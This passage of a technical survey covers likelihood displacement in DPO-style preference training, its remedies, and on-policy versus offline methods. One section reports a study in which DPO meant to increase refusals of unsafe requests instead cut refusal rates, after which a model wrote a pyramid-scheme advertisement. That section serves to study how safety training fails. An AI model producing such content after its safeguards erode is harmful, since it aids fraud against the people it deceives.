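Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They used prompts that present a statement and ask whether the model would say it. After one epoch of supervised training, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, with one token as the preferred response and another as the rejected response. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs with different prompts.

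| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | other forms of "no"; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

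The switch to an opposite answer was often brief. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 25 nearly all the probability had moved to "no" with a leading space. In the Gemma-2B runs and the "Sure over Yes" runs, the preferred token ended more than 0.8 above its starting probability, so the falls in the table were temporary. The experiment rules out some explanations of displacement. Earlier work had attributed it to having many training examples or many tokens per response, but displacement occurred here with neither. It also occurred without the initial supervised training and with IPO in place of DPO.

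For longer responses, the hidden states at every position matter as well. Razin and colleagues condense their effect into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Writing $H^+$ and $H^-$ for the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and the rejected response, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the gradient condition, with summed hidden states in place of gradients. Calling it a similarity score is slightly misleading, because two identical responses score zero rather than the maximum. A pair scores high when the rejected response's summed hidden states point in the same direction as the preferred response's and have a larger magnitude, which usually means the rejected response is longer. The score also simplifies the theorem by setting all its coefficients to one, although only about 69% of them were positive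 on average.

The score still predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues took groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback at five levels of the score and trained Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each group separately. The higher a group's score, the more the likelihood of its preferred responses fell, without exception, and in the lowest-scoring groups that likelihood rose. Results were similar with the AlpacaFarm dataset and with the OLMo-1B model.

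They repeated the test with edit distance, Pal and colleagues' proposed measure of shared text. It did not predict displacement, and preferred responses became more likely in almost every group. This counts against shared tokens as a general explanation. However, free-form answers written by different models rarely differ by only a few tokens, so the explanation may still hold for near-identical mathematics solutions.

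### When the fall does harm

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Displacement does harm when a whole family of good responses loses probability together. A fall in the preferred response's probability alone makes no difference that a user would notice, because a response with a log-probability of −139 practically never appears anyway.

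In one such case, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. They took 435 requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe prompts, and used 85% for training. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred response. If both answers had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

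One epoch of DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell similarly on the held-out requests. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so the drop was not a trade of safety for helpfulness.

Both models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. For a request to advertise a pyramid scheme, one refusal began "I cannot write an email" and the other "I can't help you". Because the two answers meant the same thing, lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowered the probability of the preferred one. After training, Llama wrote the advertisement. Razin and colleagues found a similar drop when they trained only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal.

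The drop might be smaller with a lower learning rate. The experiments used the highest rate at which the loss still fell, which was 50 times the rate in the paper's UltraFeedback runs. The paper also doesn't claim that DPO usually has this effect, and takes DPO's success in general instruction training as a sign that displacement is often benign there.

They then compared three remedies: adding a supervised term to the loss, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, and replacing the pairs with human-labelled ones that each contain one refusal and one non-refusal. The numbers are average changes in the log-probability of the preferred responses.

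| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the supervised term |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |

Of the first three methods, filtering increased refusals the most, yet in Gemma the preferred refusals lost nearly as much probability with filtering as without it. The probability apparently moved to other refusals, because almost every filtered pair had a clear contrast. A developer who tracked only the log-probability of the preferred responses would have judged the supervised term better than filtering.

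A large fall can also be harmless because it may come from very few tokens. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, measured how DPO changed each token's log-probability in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most tokens changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in a response typically fell by about 10, enough to make the whole response 22,000 times less likely. The model may have learned to choose a different word at that point. Im and colleagues suggest that this is how DPO can improve a model's answers while making the preferred responses less likely.

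### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to add the usual supervised loss on the preferred response, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$, to the DPO loss. This raises $c_1$ above $c_2$ in the update, so the gradients have to overlap more before the preferred response becomes less likely. $\lambda$ needs tuning. Razin and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and found 0.1 best for Llama and 1 best for Gemma. Like imitation, the added term can make the model worse when the preferred responses are worse than the model's own.

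DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues, limits that pull by adding a penalty only when the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model. Neither method controls which other responses become more likely.

Filtering by CHES score takes only one forward pass over the dataset, but it discards data. In the refusal experiment, it worked when Razin and colleagues kept up to 15% of the training pairs, or about 55 of some 370. Beyond that, the refusal rate fell again. So few pairs may be enough for a narrow goal such as refusal. They leave open whether filtering helps in general instruction training, where the discarded pairs may teach something useful.

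The gating method of Mouiche and Bahi, which weakens the negative gradient for improbable rejected responses, multiplies each rejected response's log-ratio in the DPO loss by

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The factor is 0.99 at $s = 0.2$, 0.5 at $s = 0.1$ and 0.02 at $s = 0.02$. On Pythia-410M, this turned an average fall of 11.90 in the preferred responses' log-probability into a gain of 1.17. DPO-Shift, which weakens the rejected term by the same schedule for all pairs, still left a fall of 10.60.

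Gating also shrinks the margin, so part of the improvement could come from milder training. IPO offers a fair comparison because it happened to reach the same margin as the gated model. With IPO, preferred responses fell by 0.95, and unrelated responses fell by 7.82, more than five times as much as with gating. Gating therefore seems to do more than stop training early, but its threshold has to be chosen carefully. In a variant that started from a model fine-tuned on both responses, Mouiche and Bahi set the threshold to 0.03 for every model. The gate hardly acted on Pythia-410M at that setting, and the preferred responses fell by 5.42.

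Luo and colleagues change the optimiser instead of the loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation computes each gradient at slightly shifted parameters, which makes the update depend on how sharply the loss curves. A shift of the right sign slows the growth in prediction error that negative steps cause. Along a direction of curvature $\lambda$, a negative step of size $\eta$ then multiplies the error by

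$$1 + \eta\mu\,(\lambda - \rho\lambda^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the squared length of the feature vector and $\rho$ grows with the size of the shift. The slowdown is greatest along the most curved directions. The full method needs a second forward and backward pass and nearly doubles the computation. Luo and colleagues therefore shift only the output layer, which adds very little. In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, sharpness-aware training raised the preferred responses and stopped the growth of the model's most likely ones. Their theory assumes fixed features, though. In that setting Razin and colleagues prove that a one-token preferred response cannot fall under DPO, so the theory explains how the method limits the squeezing effect but not how it acts on overlapping hidden states.

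The third proposal from 2026 aims directly at the freed probability. Im and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The only training pair prefers B to A. If both lose probability, C gains, although no one ever compared it with anything. Their method, N-DPO, therefore penalises any change in the total probability of the pair:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x) + \bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)^2$$

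The bars mean that each probability is a geometric mean over tokens, which keeps the length of a response from dominating. In the example, A and B must keep a total of 0.7, so C stays at 0.3 and B can gain only what A loses. The penalty's gradient acts mostly on tokens that have become very improbable, which is useful if a few such tokens cause most of the fall. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Im and colleagues report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks. The drawback is that if the model could write something better than either response, the penalty discourages moving probability to it from those two, because it holds their total constant.

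These results come from the papers that propose the methods. In those papers, the largest models used to test gating and sharpness-aware steps have 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

### Collapse despite a supervised term

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) independently tested several of these remedies. They trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 driving scenarios, each with four responses ranked by how severe their physical consequences would be. Their loss trains the model to rank all four by average log-probability per token, without a reference model. On new scenarios, the trained model ranked the best response first 99.5% of the time, but when generating text, it mostly repeated the meaningless token "textt". That token had received 89% of the probability that training removed from the base model's choices.

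The squeezing effect does not explain this, because it raises the probability of tokens that are already likely. The tokens that gained the most probability in these experiments typically started 17 to 39 units of log-probability below the base model's most likely token.

Li and colleagues found that training had shifted the final hidden states by nearly the same vector at every position, for every prompt, and for both preferred and rejected responses. In four collapsed models, this shift lowered the scores of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 per token but changed the difference between them by no more than 2.7. Because the loss depends on this difference, it did little to stop the shift. The output layer converts the shift into a bonus for particular tokens. Once a token's bonus exceeds the base model's margin in favor of its top token, it can become the most likely token instead.

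The paper's interventions are strong evidence that the shift causes the collapse. Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the base model made that model repeat the token too, but adding random vectors of the same length did not. In the collapsed model, subtracting half of the shift's effect on the logits reduced degenerate outputs from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. When trained with the same ranking loss, 14 of 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters collapsed within six times the original training budget.

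Ordinary DPO did not collapse. The table compares losses for training Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback pairs. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and no reference model. The second column shows the margin per token at which a loss's gradient is close to zero, and the last shows how often a reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the base model's.

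| Loss | Margin per token | Freed probability on one token | Degenerate outputs | Preferred to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 42 | 97% | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 42 | 86% | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 2.4 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters, triple budget | 2.4 | 27% | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | 0.3 | 4% | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, triple budget | 0.3 | 4% | 1% | 66% |

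DPO's weight on a pair falls to about 1% of its initial value when $\beta m$ reaches 5. At β = 0.1, this is a margin of 50 for the whole response, or about 0.3 per token for a response of 182 tokens. The ranking loss with β = 0.12 needs a margin of 42 per token for the same reduction. DPO is safer here because its updates become small at a much lower margin, and the second row shows that the reference model isn't the reason. Models trained with SimPO at the normal budget rarely repeated themselves but often produced strings of unrelated words, which explains SimPO's low score in the last column.

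Li and colleagues tested three remedies by adding each one separately to their ranking loss and training on the driving data for three times the original budget. All three runs collapsed by the paper's criterion. In each, a single rare token still received most of the freed probability: 71% with a supervised term, 78% with the N-DPO penalty and 81% with the DPO-Positive penalty.

That criterion is strict, however, and only 2% of outputs with the supervised term were degenerate, compared with 18% for N-DPO and 24% for DPO-Positive. Li and colleagues' remedy, which hides the shared shift from the loss and penalises its effect on the logits, gave 6–12% degenerate outputs. They explain that when a supervised term prevents immediate collapse, the rare token takes over only after the end of the desired answer, where the term has no influence. On UltraFeedback, the supervised term performed about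 as well as their remedy, with answers preferred to the base model's on 64% of prompts, compared with 65% for the remedy. These experiments did not test the three additions in combination with ordinary DPO, which did not need them here. Each result outside the main settings comes from a single random seed.

The preferred response's probability was again a poor warning sign. In Gemma-2-9B it rose slightly under the ranking loss, yet 11 of 12 saved outputs repeated forms of the word "crash". Ranking accuracy was misleading. Across 17 UltraFeedback runs with different losses, the models that ranked new pairs more accurately tended to write answers that the reward model scored lower (rank correlation −0.78).

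## What does sampling from the current model add?

As training on fixed pairs changes what a model writes, the model may start to produce responses that nobody has compared with any others. On-policy training scores these new responses and makes the bad ones less likely.

Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, each with a probability of one third, and raters like the medium one best. In every training pair, the medium answer is the preferred response and the short one is the rejected response. Suppose also that the network represents length on a single scale, so raising the medium answer's logit relative to the short one's raises the long answer's by twice as much. The table shows the probabilities after DPO has widened the logit margin between the medium and short answers by 1.

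| | Short (rejected) | Medium (preferred) | Long (in no pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The model ranks every pair correctly, but it now mostly writes the long answer. More training on the same pairs would make this worse. If the model instead trains on its own samples, two out of three are long, a scorer rates them below the medium ones, and the next update makes long answers less likely. A model trained on Geng and colleagues' pairs went wrong in the same way, learning to write 81 bold headings per response. A judge scoring its new responses during training could have stopped this early.

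This example is adapted from Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024). *The Importance of Online Data* uses the original to make the more hopeful point that DPO can find the best response, even if it appears in no pair, when it lies further along the same scale. The pairs are identical in both cases, so the only way to distinguish the cases is to judge the long answer itself.

Training on samples from the current model corrects frequent errors first. With eight samples per prompt, a response with a probability of two thirds almost always appears, while one with a probability of 1% appears for about 8% of prompts. Rare errors matter less to users, but sampling can also take a long time to find rare good responses.

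### What each method must assume about its data

Song and colleagues build a theory on coverage, meaning how well the training responses include those that the trained policy may come to produce. They assume that the pairs come from the reference model. Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires one limit that holds for every policy $\pi$ and every response:

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

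Global coverage applies to every policy, including one that always writes the reference model's least likely response, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least one divided by that response's probability. If the reference model can write a 200-token response in which each token has probability one half, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least $10^{60}$. Local coverage requires such a limit, $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$, only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ and can be much smaller.

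Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. For DPO, the learned reward is the one that the policy implies, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant. Song and colleagues prove that the trained policy falls short of the best value of the KL-penalised objective by at most the order of

$$C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for DPO} \qquad\text{and}\qquad C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for reinforcement learning}$$

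DPO and IPO provably need global coverage. Without it, some policy fits the data as well as the theory requires and still has an objective value of minus infinity.

Reinforcement learning needs less because the reward model's output has limits and the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy itself writes. Suppose the learned rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$. The best policy must score at least as well on the objective as the reference model, which pays no penalty. Its average reward can be higher by at most $2R$, so

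$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le 2R$$

With $R = 1$ and β = 0.1, the divergence is at most 20. The formula for the optimum, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$, also implies that no response's probability can grow by more than a factor of $e^{2R/\beta}$, about 485 million here. A response that starts at a probability of $10^{-60}$ therefore still practically never appears.

To compare the two methods, suppose the reference model writes the short answer 49.5% of the time, the medium answer 49.5% and the long answer 1%. Raters prefer medium to short in 73% of pairs, no pair contains the long answer, and β is 1.

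| Policy | Short | Medium | Long | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.69 | 0 |
| DPO, long answer stays rare | 0.266 | 0.724 | 0.010 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| DPO, long answer takes over | 0.027 | 0.073 | 0.900 | 0.58 | 3.83 |
| Reinforcement learning, long answer overrated | 0.265 | 0.720 | 0.015 | 0.58 | 0.11 |

Both DPO policies make the medium answer 2.7 times as likely as the short one. The loss measures only this ratio, so both policies are optimal. In the last row, rewards lie between 0 and 1. The reward model wrongly gives the long answer the maximum reward of 1, but that answer's probability rises only from 1% to 1.5%.

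The theorem shows that bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them. With independent logits, DPO would leave the long answer at 0.9%, so the long answer can dominate only if the network generalises badly. An objective of minus infinity also requires a reference model that gives some response a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax never does. The advantage of reinforcement learning depends on bounded rewards as well as on sampling. Song and colleagues acknowledge that an unbounded reward model would fail in the same way, and they justify assuming bounded rewards by noting that rewards are commonly clipped or normalised. They also have to assume that $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ is reasonably small, because it can grow exponentially with the permitted divergence.

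### Fresh samples without scores

Song and colleagues then tested how much the KL penalty contributes when nobody scores the new samples. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), trains on fixed pairs with the DPO loss and adds a penalty $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, estimated from the current policy's own responses. Each sampled response gets the coefficient $-\lambda\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. A response that is 148 times as likely under the current policy as under the reference model therefore gets about $-5\lambda$, whether it is good or bad.

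They trained two Pythia models on TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, and used GPT-4 as the judge. The results are averages over three runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

DPO's loss also contains the reference model, but it measures the distance from that model only on the responses in the pairs. The theory predicts the lower divergence under HyPO. HyPO again kept the policy closer to the reference model in a test with five epochs of training instead of one.

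The gains were smaller on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where Song and colleagues trained only the last four layers. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 26.0 to 28.4 with DPO and to 30.7 with HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO barely changed it, at 8.09. HyPO's win rates in summarisation were below published results for PPO, which, unlike HyPO, scores its samples.

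### The comparisons of 2024

In *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Tang and colleagues found that online methods did better than offline ones and tested possible reasons. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could explain the gap by itself. The gap appeared with both contrastive and non-contrastive losses, and larger policies did not remove it. They concluded that on-policy sampling itself was indispensable, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that attributes the gap to coverage.

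They also found that policies trained offline were better at telling which of two responses was preferred but worse at writing good responses. This fits Li and colleagues' later finding that better ranking accuracy was associated with lower-scoring answers.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu and colleagues got better results with PPO than with DPO. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of sampling from the current model, because PPO and DPO also differ in the loss and in the use of a reward model. They also constructed a case in which DPO chooses a response that reinforcement learning would never give, and concluded that the solutions of reinforcement learning are a subset of DPO's. Song and colleagues object that this construction allows arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward and assumes that raters always agree. Their own counterexample needs neither assumption.

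Tajwar and colleagues studied how recent the samples need to be. They described a trade-off between drawing more samples and taking more gradient steps on the same ones, and found that PPO, which uses clipping, tolerated reuse better than REINFORCE.

Tajwar and colleagues found that on-policy sampling helped most on problems whose best responses are unlikely under the reference model, and they recommend it for those problems. Each round of training makes somewhat better responses more common, so the next round can sample and build on them. A fixed sample from the reference model contains few of the best responses, however long training continues. They also found that on-policy sampling and a contrastive loss helped more together than either did alone, which supports running DPO in rounds on fresh samples.

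### Newer tests of online and offline DPO

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, replacing the fixed worst responses with new samples from the current policy slightly raised the AlpacaEval 2 score but lowered the scores on the other four benchmarks. This is only a partial comparison because only the rejected responses were new. They were also probably better than the ones they replaced, which would have narrowed the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses. Pan and colleagues also cite evidence that relying too heavily on on-policy data can make training unstable and sharply reduce performance, so they studied mixtures of on-policy and offline data.

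Kalisz, Simons and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference outside language. In *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget*, they trained Boltz-2, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, to improve its predictions for calmodulin, a protein of 144 amino acids. They scored each prediction from 0 to 1 against the known structure, where values above 0.5 mean that the overall fold is right. Predictions that scored above the median became preferred samples, and those below it became rejected ones.

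Both versions of DPO could score the same number of structures. The offline version drew all of them from the original model and trained on the resulting pairs until it converged. The online version spread them over the training epochs and drew each batch from the current model. With 1,000 structures, online DPO reached an average score of 0.708. Offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 whether it had 100, 500 or 1,000 structures. The gap was negligible at 100, when online DPO had few new structures to learn from in each epoch.

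The offline pairs came from the same model at the start of training, so the two versions differed in how recent their samples were. But the online version also reset its reference model to the current policy at the start of every epoch, which acts much like lowering β, as in repeated rounds of reward-weighted regression. Some of the online gain may therefore come from a weaker KL penalty, which Kalisz and colleagues did not test separately. The comparison also covers only one protein. Online DPO beat offline DPO, but two methods that searched for better structures without changing the model's parameters scored higher still, at about 0.73 and 0.81.

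*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports results for all four combinations of data source and loss on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model. For online training, the model generated eight images per prompt, and five scoring models ranked them. The best image became the preferred one and the worst became the rejected one. The offline pairs came from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human choices. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original model, averaged over the same five scoring models.

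| Training | Offline images | Online images |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning on preferred images | 71.4% | 50.9% |
| DPO | 65.1% | 74.9% |

Online sampling raised DPO's average by almost ten points and lowered supervised learning's by about twenty. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the online images, which they generated in only ten steps, so even the preferred ones were often worse than those in the dataset. Supervised learning copies this low quality, while DPO can still learn from the difference between a poor image and a worse one. The result agrees with the earlier finding that how well imitation works depends on how good the preferred responses are compared with the model's own.

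They also conclude that supervised learning on offline images falls behind the preference methods, but in their results offline DPO scored lower than supervised learning with four of the five scorers. The ten-point gain for online DPO is also hard to interpret, because the scorers used to label its pairs were also used to evaluate the results. Offline DPO was trained on human choices, so the experiment changed both the labels and the images.

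### Why does sampling help if it adds no information?

In the protein study, each score compared a new structure with the correct one, so sampling added new information. For language models, the scorer is usually a reward model trained on preference pairs that DPO could have used directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) points out that training a reward model on the pairs can only lose information about the preferences, and that sampling from the policy cannot add any.

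In an idealised case, the extra steps change nothing. The algebra behind DPO shows that the optimal policy for a reward model has the same loss on the pairs as the reward model itself. If every possible reward model corresponds to a policy that the language model can represent, and every such policy corresponds to a possible reward model, then minimising one loss also minimises the other. *All roads lead to likelihood*, an online commentary, stresses that this equivalence depends on specific assumptions about the structure of the reward model.

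Swamy and colleagues think that real training departs from the ideal because judging is often easier than writing, which they call a generation-verification gap. For example, checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication, but finding the two factors of 8,633 takes many attempts. If a simple rule explains the preferences, a reward model may learn it from relatively few pairs. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple rule, which are far fewer than all the policies the network could represent. Swamy and colleagues argue that this smaller search needs less data than offline training.

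In the factoring example, a reward model that has learned to multiply can score attempts at thousands of problems that no rater saw. These scores add no information about the raters, but they apply the learned rule to new attempts, and the policy can learn from the results. DPO has to learn how to find factors from the original pairs alone. Tang and colleagues' policies judged well but wrote badly after offline training, as one would expect if judging is easier than writing.

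The explanation is still a hypothesis, but Swamy and colleagues found it better supported than the alternatives they considered. There are at least three reasons to be cautious about it.

A reward model built from a copy of the language model is about the same size, so any simplicity has to lie in the rule it learns, which is much harder to measure. The claim that this simplicity explains the online advantage can still be tested, because the advantage should then shrink on tasks where judging a response is as hard as writing it.

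HyPO improved on DPO by using fresh samples, but without a separate reward model or any new scores, so an easily learned judge cannot explain its gain. Keeping the policy close to the reference model seems to help on its own, as the coverage theory predicts. Both explanations can be true, and the experiments so far don't show how much each contributes to online methods' advantage.

The third concerns the assumption of exact optimisation. In practice, two methods with the same optimum can produce different policies, for example because of likelihood displacement, even when judging responses is no easier than writing them.

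### Scorer errors and costs

On-policy training improves the policy only to the extent that the scorer rates the new responses accurately. A reward model is trained on older responses and becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from them. Each additional sample is also another chance to get a response that the scorer overrates. Suppose all responses are equally good and the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer then overrates the highest-scoring of four responses by 1.0 on average, and the highest-scoring of 100 by 2.5. Training on the highest-scoring responses reinforces whatever made the scorer overrate them.

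Offline DPO also learns from wrong labels, but their number stays fixed. On-policy training can produce new ones at every step, so the KL penalty matters more there than the coverage theorem alone suggests. Using the same scorers for training and evaluation, as in the image study, can hide these errors because an overrated image counts as a success during both.

Whether sampling slows training depends on how long a response takes to generate and score. In the protein study, with 1,000 structures, an online DPO run took about an hour and a half, compared with 22 hours for offline DPO, which trained to convergence on all its pairs. For agents that search the web, each sample involves many calls to outside services. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ran 50 steps of GRPO on such an agent, which cost about $350 in search fees and took 20 to 30 minutes per step. Large bursts of requests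 also risked hitting the services' rate limits.

They therefore trained their own agent, OffSeeker, entirely offline. Starting from Qwen3-8B, they used supervised learning on 33,000 successful searches by stronger models, then DPO on 21,000 pairs. The supervised model itself produced the searches in these pairs, and another model scored them. DPO raised scores on all six benchmarks by 1.0 to 3.9 points. OffSeeker beat WebExplorer-8B, a similar agent trained with online reinforcement learning, on three benchmarks and lost on the other three.

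The paper's title says that online reinforcement learning "is not all you need", and the results support that claim. But they don't show that online training would have added little, because Zhou and colleagues did not continue OffSeeker's training with the same loss on fresh samples. The results they collected for other agents before and after reinforcement learning vary widely. The table shows accuracy in per cent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and on its Chinese version.

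| Agent | Training after supervised learning | BrowseComp | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B | offline DPO | 10.6 → 12.8 | 24.2 → 26.6 |
| DeepDive-9B | reinforcement learning | 5.6 → 6.3 | 15.7 → 15.1 |
| WebSailor-v2-30B | reinforcement learning | 24.4 → 35.3 | 28.3 → 44.1 |

WebSailor-v2 gained far more from reinforcement learning than OffSeeker did from DPO, while DeepDive hardly gained. The agents differ in size and training data, so the table cannot show which method is better, but it does show that online training can add much more than two points.

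Zhou and colleagues count OffSeeker's search fees during training as zero, which leaves out the live searches needed to collect the data. Their sampled tasks needed 11.2 tool calls on average. At their price of $1 per 1,000 searches, 33,000 such tasks would cost about $370 if every call were a search, roughly as much as the 50 steps of GRPO. However, other developers can reuse the published dataset without paying for the searches again, whereas on-policy samples become much less useful once the policy has changed.

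## Do on-policy methods need a negative gradient?

GRPO and similar methods lower the probability of wrong answers, while RAFT discards those answers and trains only on the correct ones. On fresh samples, a single update by either kind of method still moves the policy in the same direction on average.

This follows from the cancellation that makes self-generated rejected responses almost drop out of DPO. Over the policy's own responses, the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ is zero, so subtracting a baseline $b$ from every reward leaves the expected update unchanged:

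$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The baseline may depend on the prompt, but not on the sampled response. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, both sides equal $\nabla_\theta p$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy answers the prompt correctly. Changing the baseline produces methods that look very different but have this same expected gradient.

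| Baseline | Weight of a correct sample | Weight of a wrong sample | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | supervised learning on correct samples |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | REINFORCE with rewards ±1, at half size |
| $p$ | $1-p$ | $-p$ | REINFORCE with the average reward as baseline |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | training on wrong samples only |

The method in the last row trains only on wrong answers, but lowering their total probability raises the total for correct answers by the same amount, because the two totals sum to one.

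### One correct answer in a group of four

Real updates use only a few samples per prompt, and then the methods do differ. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.1, and one wrong answer, C, with probability 0.6. The policy writes A once and C three times. With independent logits and a step size of 1, the softmax rule gives these logit changes:

| Training | Weights | A (correct) | B (correct, not in the group) | C (wrong) |
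|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct samples only | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.70 | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| Group mean subtracted | 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | +0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Wrong samples only | 0, −1, −1, −1 | +0.90 | +0.30 | −1.20 |

B is a good answer that happened not to appear. Its logit falls when training uses only correct samples, stays the same when the weights sum to zero, and rises when training uses only wrong samples. Over many groups, the first and last methods both change the logits of A, B and C by +0.72, +0.24 and −0.96 on average. With only correct samples, B's logit makes occasional large jumps in the groups that contain B and falls slightly in most of the others. With only wrong samples, it rises a little every time C appears.

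Subtracting the group's mean gives only three quarters of those averages, because the mean includes each response's own reward. The correct answer has a reward of 1 but raises the mean to 0.25, which leaves it a weight of 0.75. In a group of $G$ responses, the expected update is multiplied by $(G-1)/G$. Using the mean of the *other* responses as the baseline restores the full size, with weights of 1, −⅓, −⅓ and −⅓. The factor doesn't change the update's direction, so it acts like a slightly lower learning rate.

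Even the average update favours A, the likelier of the two correct answers. A's logit rises three times as much as B's because A is three times as likely. The model's answers can therefore become less varied over time under any of these methods, with or without a negative gradient.

### Keeping one correct response per prompt

Dong and colleagues' original RAFT trained on one highest-reward response per prompt, whereas the version that Xiong and colleagues tested keeps all the correct ones. Keeping all of them gives an expected update of $G\,\nabla_\theta p$ for every prompt. Keeping one at random, whenever the group contains at least one, multiplies $\nabla_\theta p$ by

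$$\frac{1-(1-p)^G}{p}$$

instead of by $G$. For groups of four, this factor is 3.4 when the model solves the prompt 10% of the time, 1.9 at 50% and 1.1 at 90%. Prompts that the model already solves reliably therefore count for less.

This changes what training maximises. Write pass@$k$ for the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, which is $1-(1-p)^k$ for a single prompt. Integrating the factor over $p$ shows that keeping one response out of four maximises

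$$\text{pass@1} + \tfrac12\,\text{pass@2} + \tfrac13\,\text{pass@3} + \tfrac14\,\text{pass@4}$$

So a method can give credit for success over several attempts without any negative gradient. In very large groups, the objective becomes $\log p$. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares more than twenty weighting rules by the total weight each gives to correct and to wrong answers at each success rate. One of these rules, MaxRL, divides the mean-subtracted reward by the group's success rate. Its objective also approaches $\log p$, but it uses negative weights.

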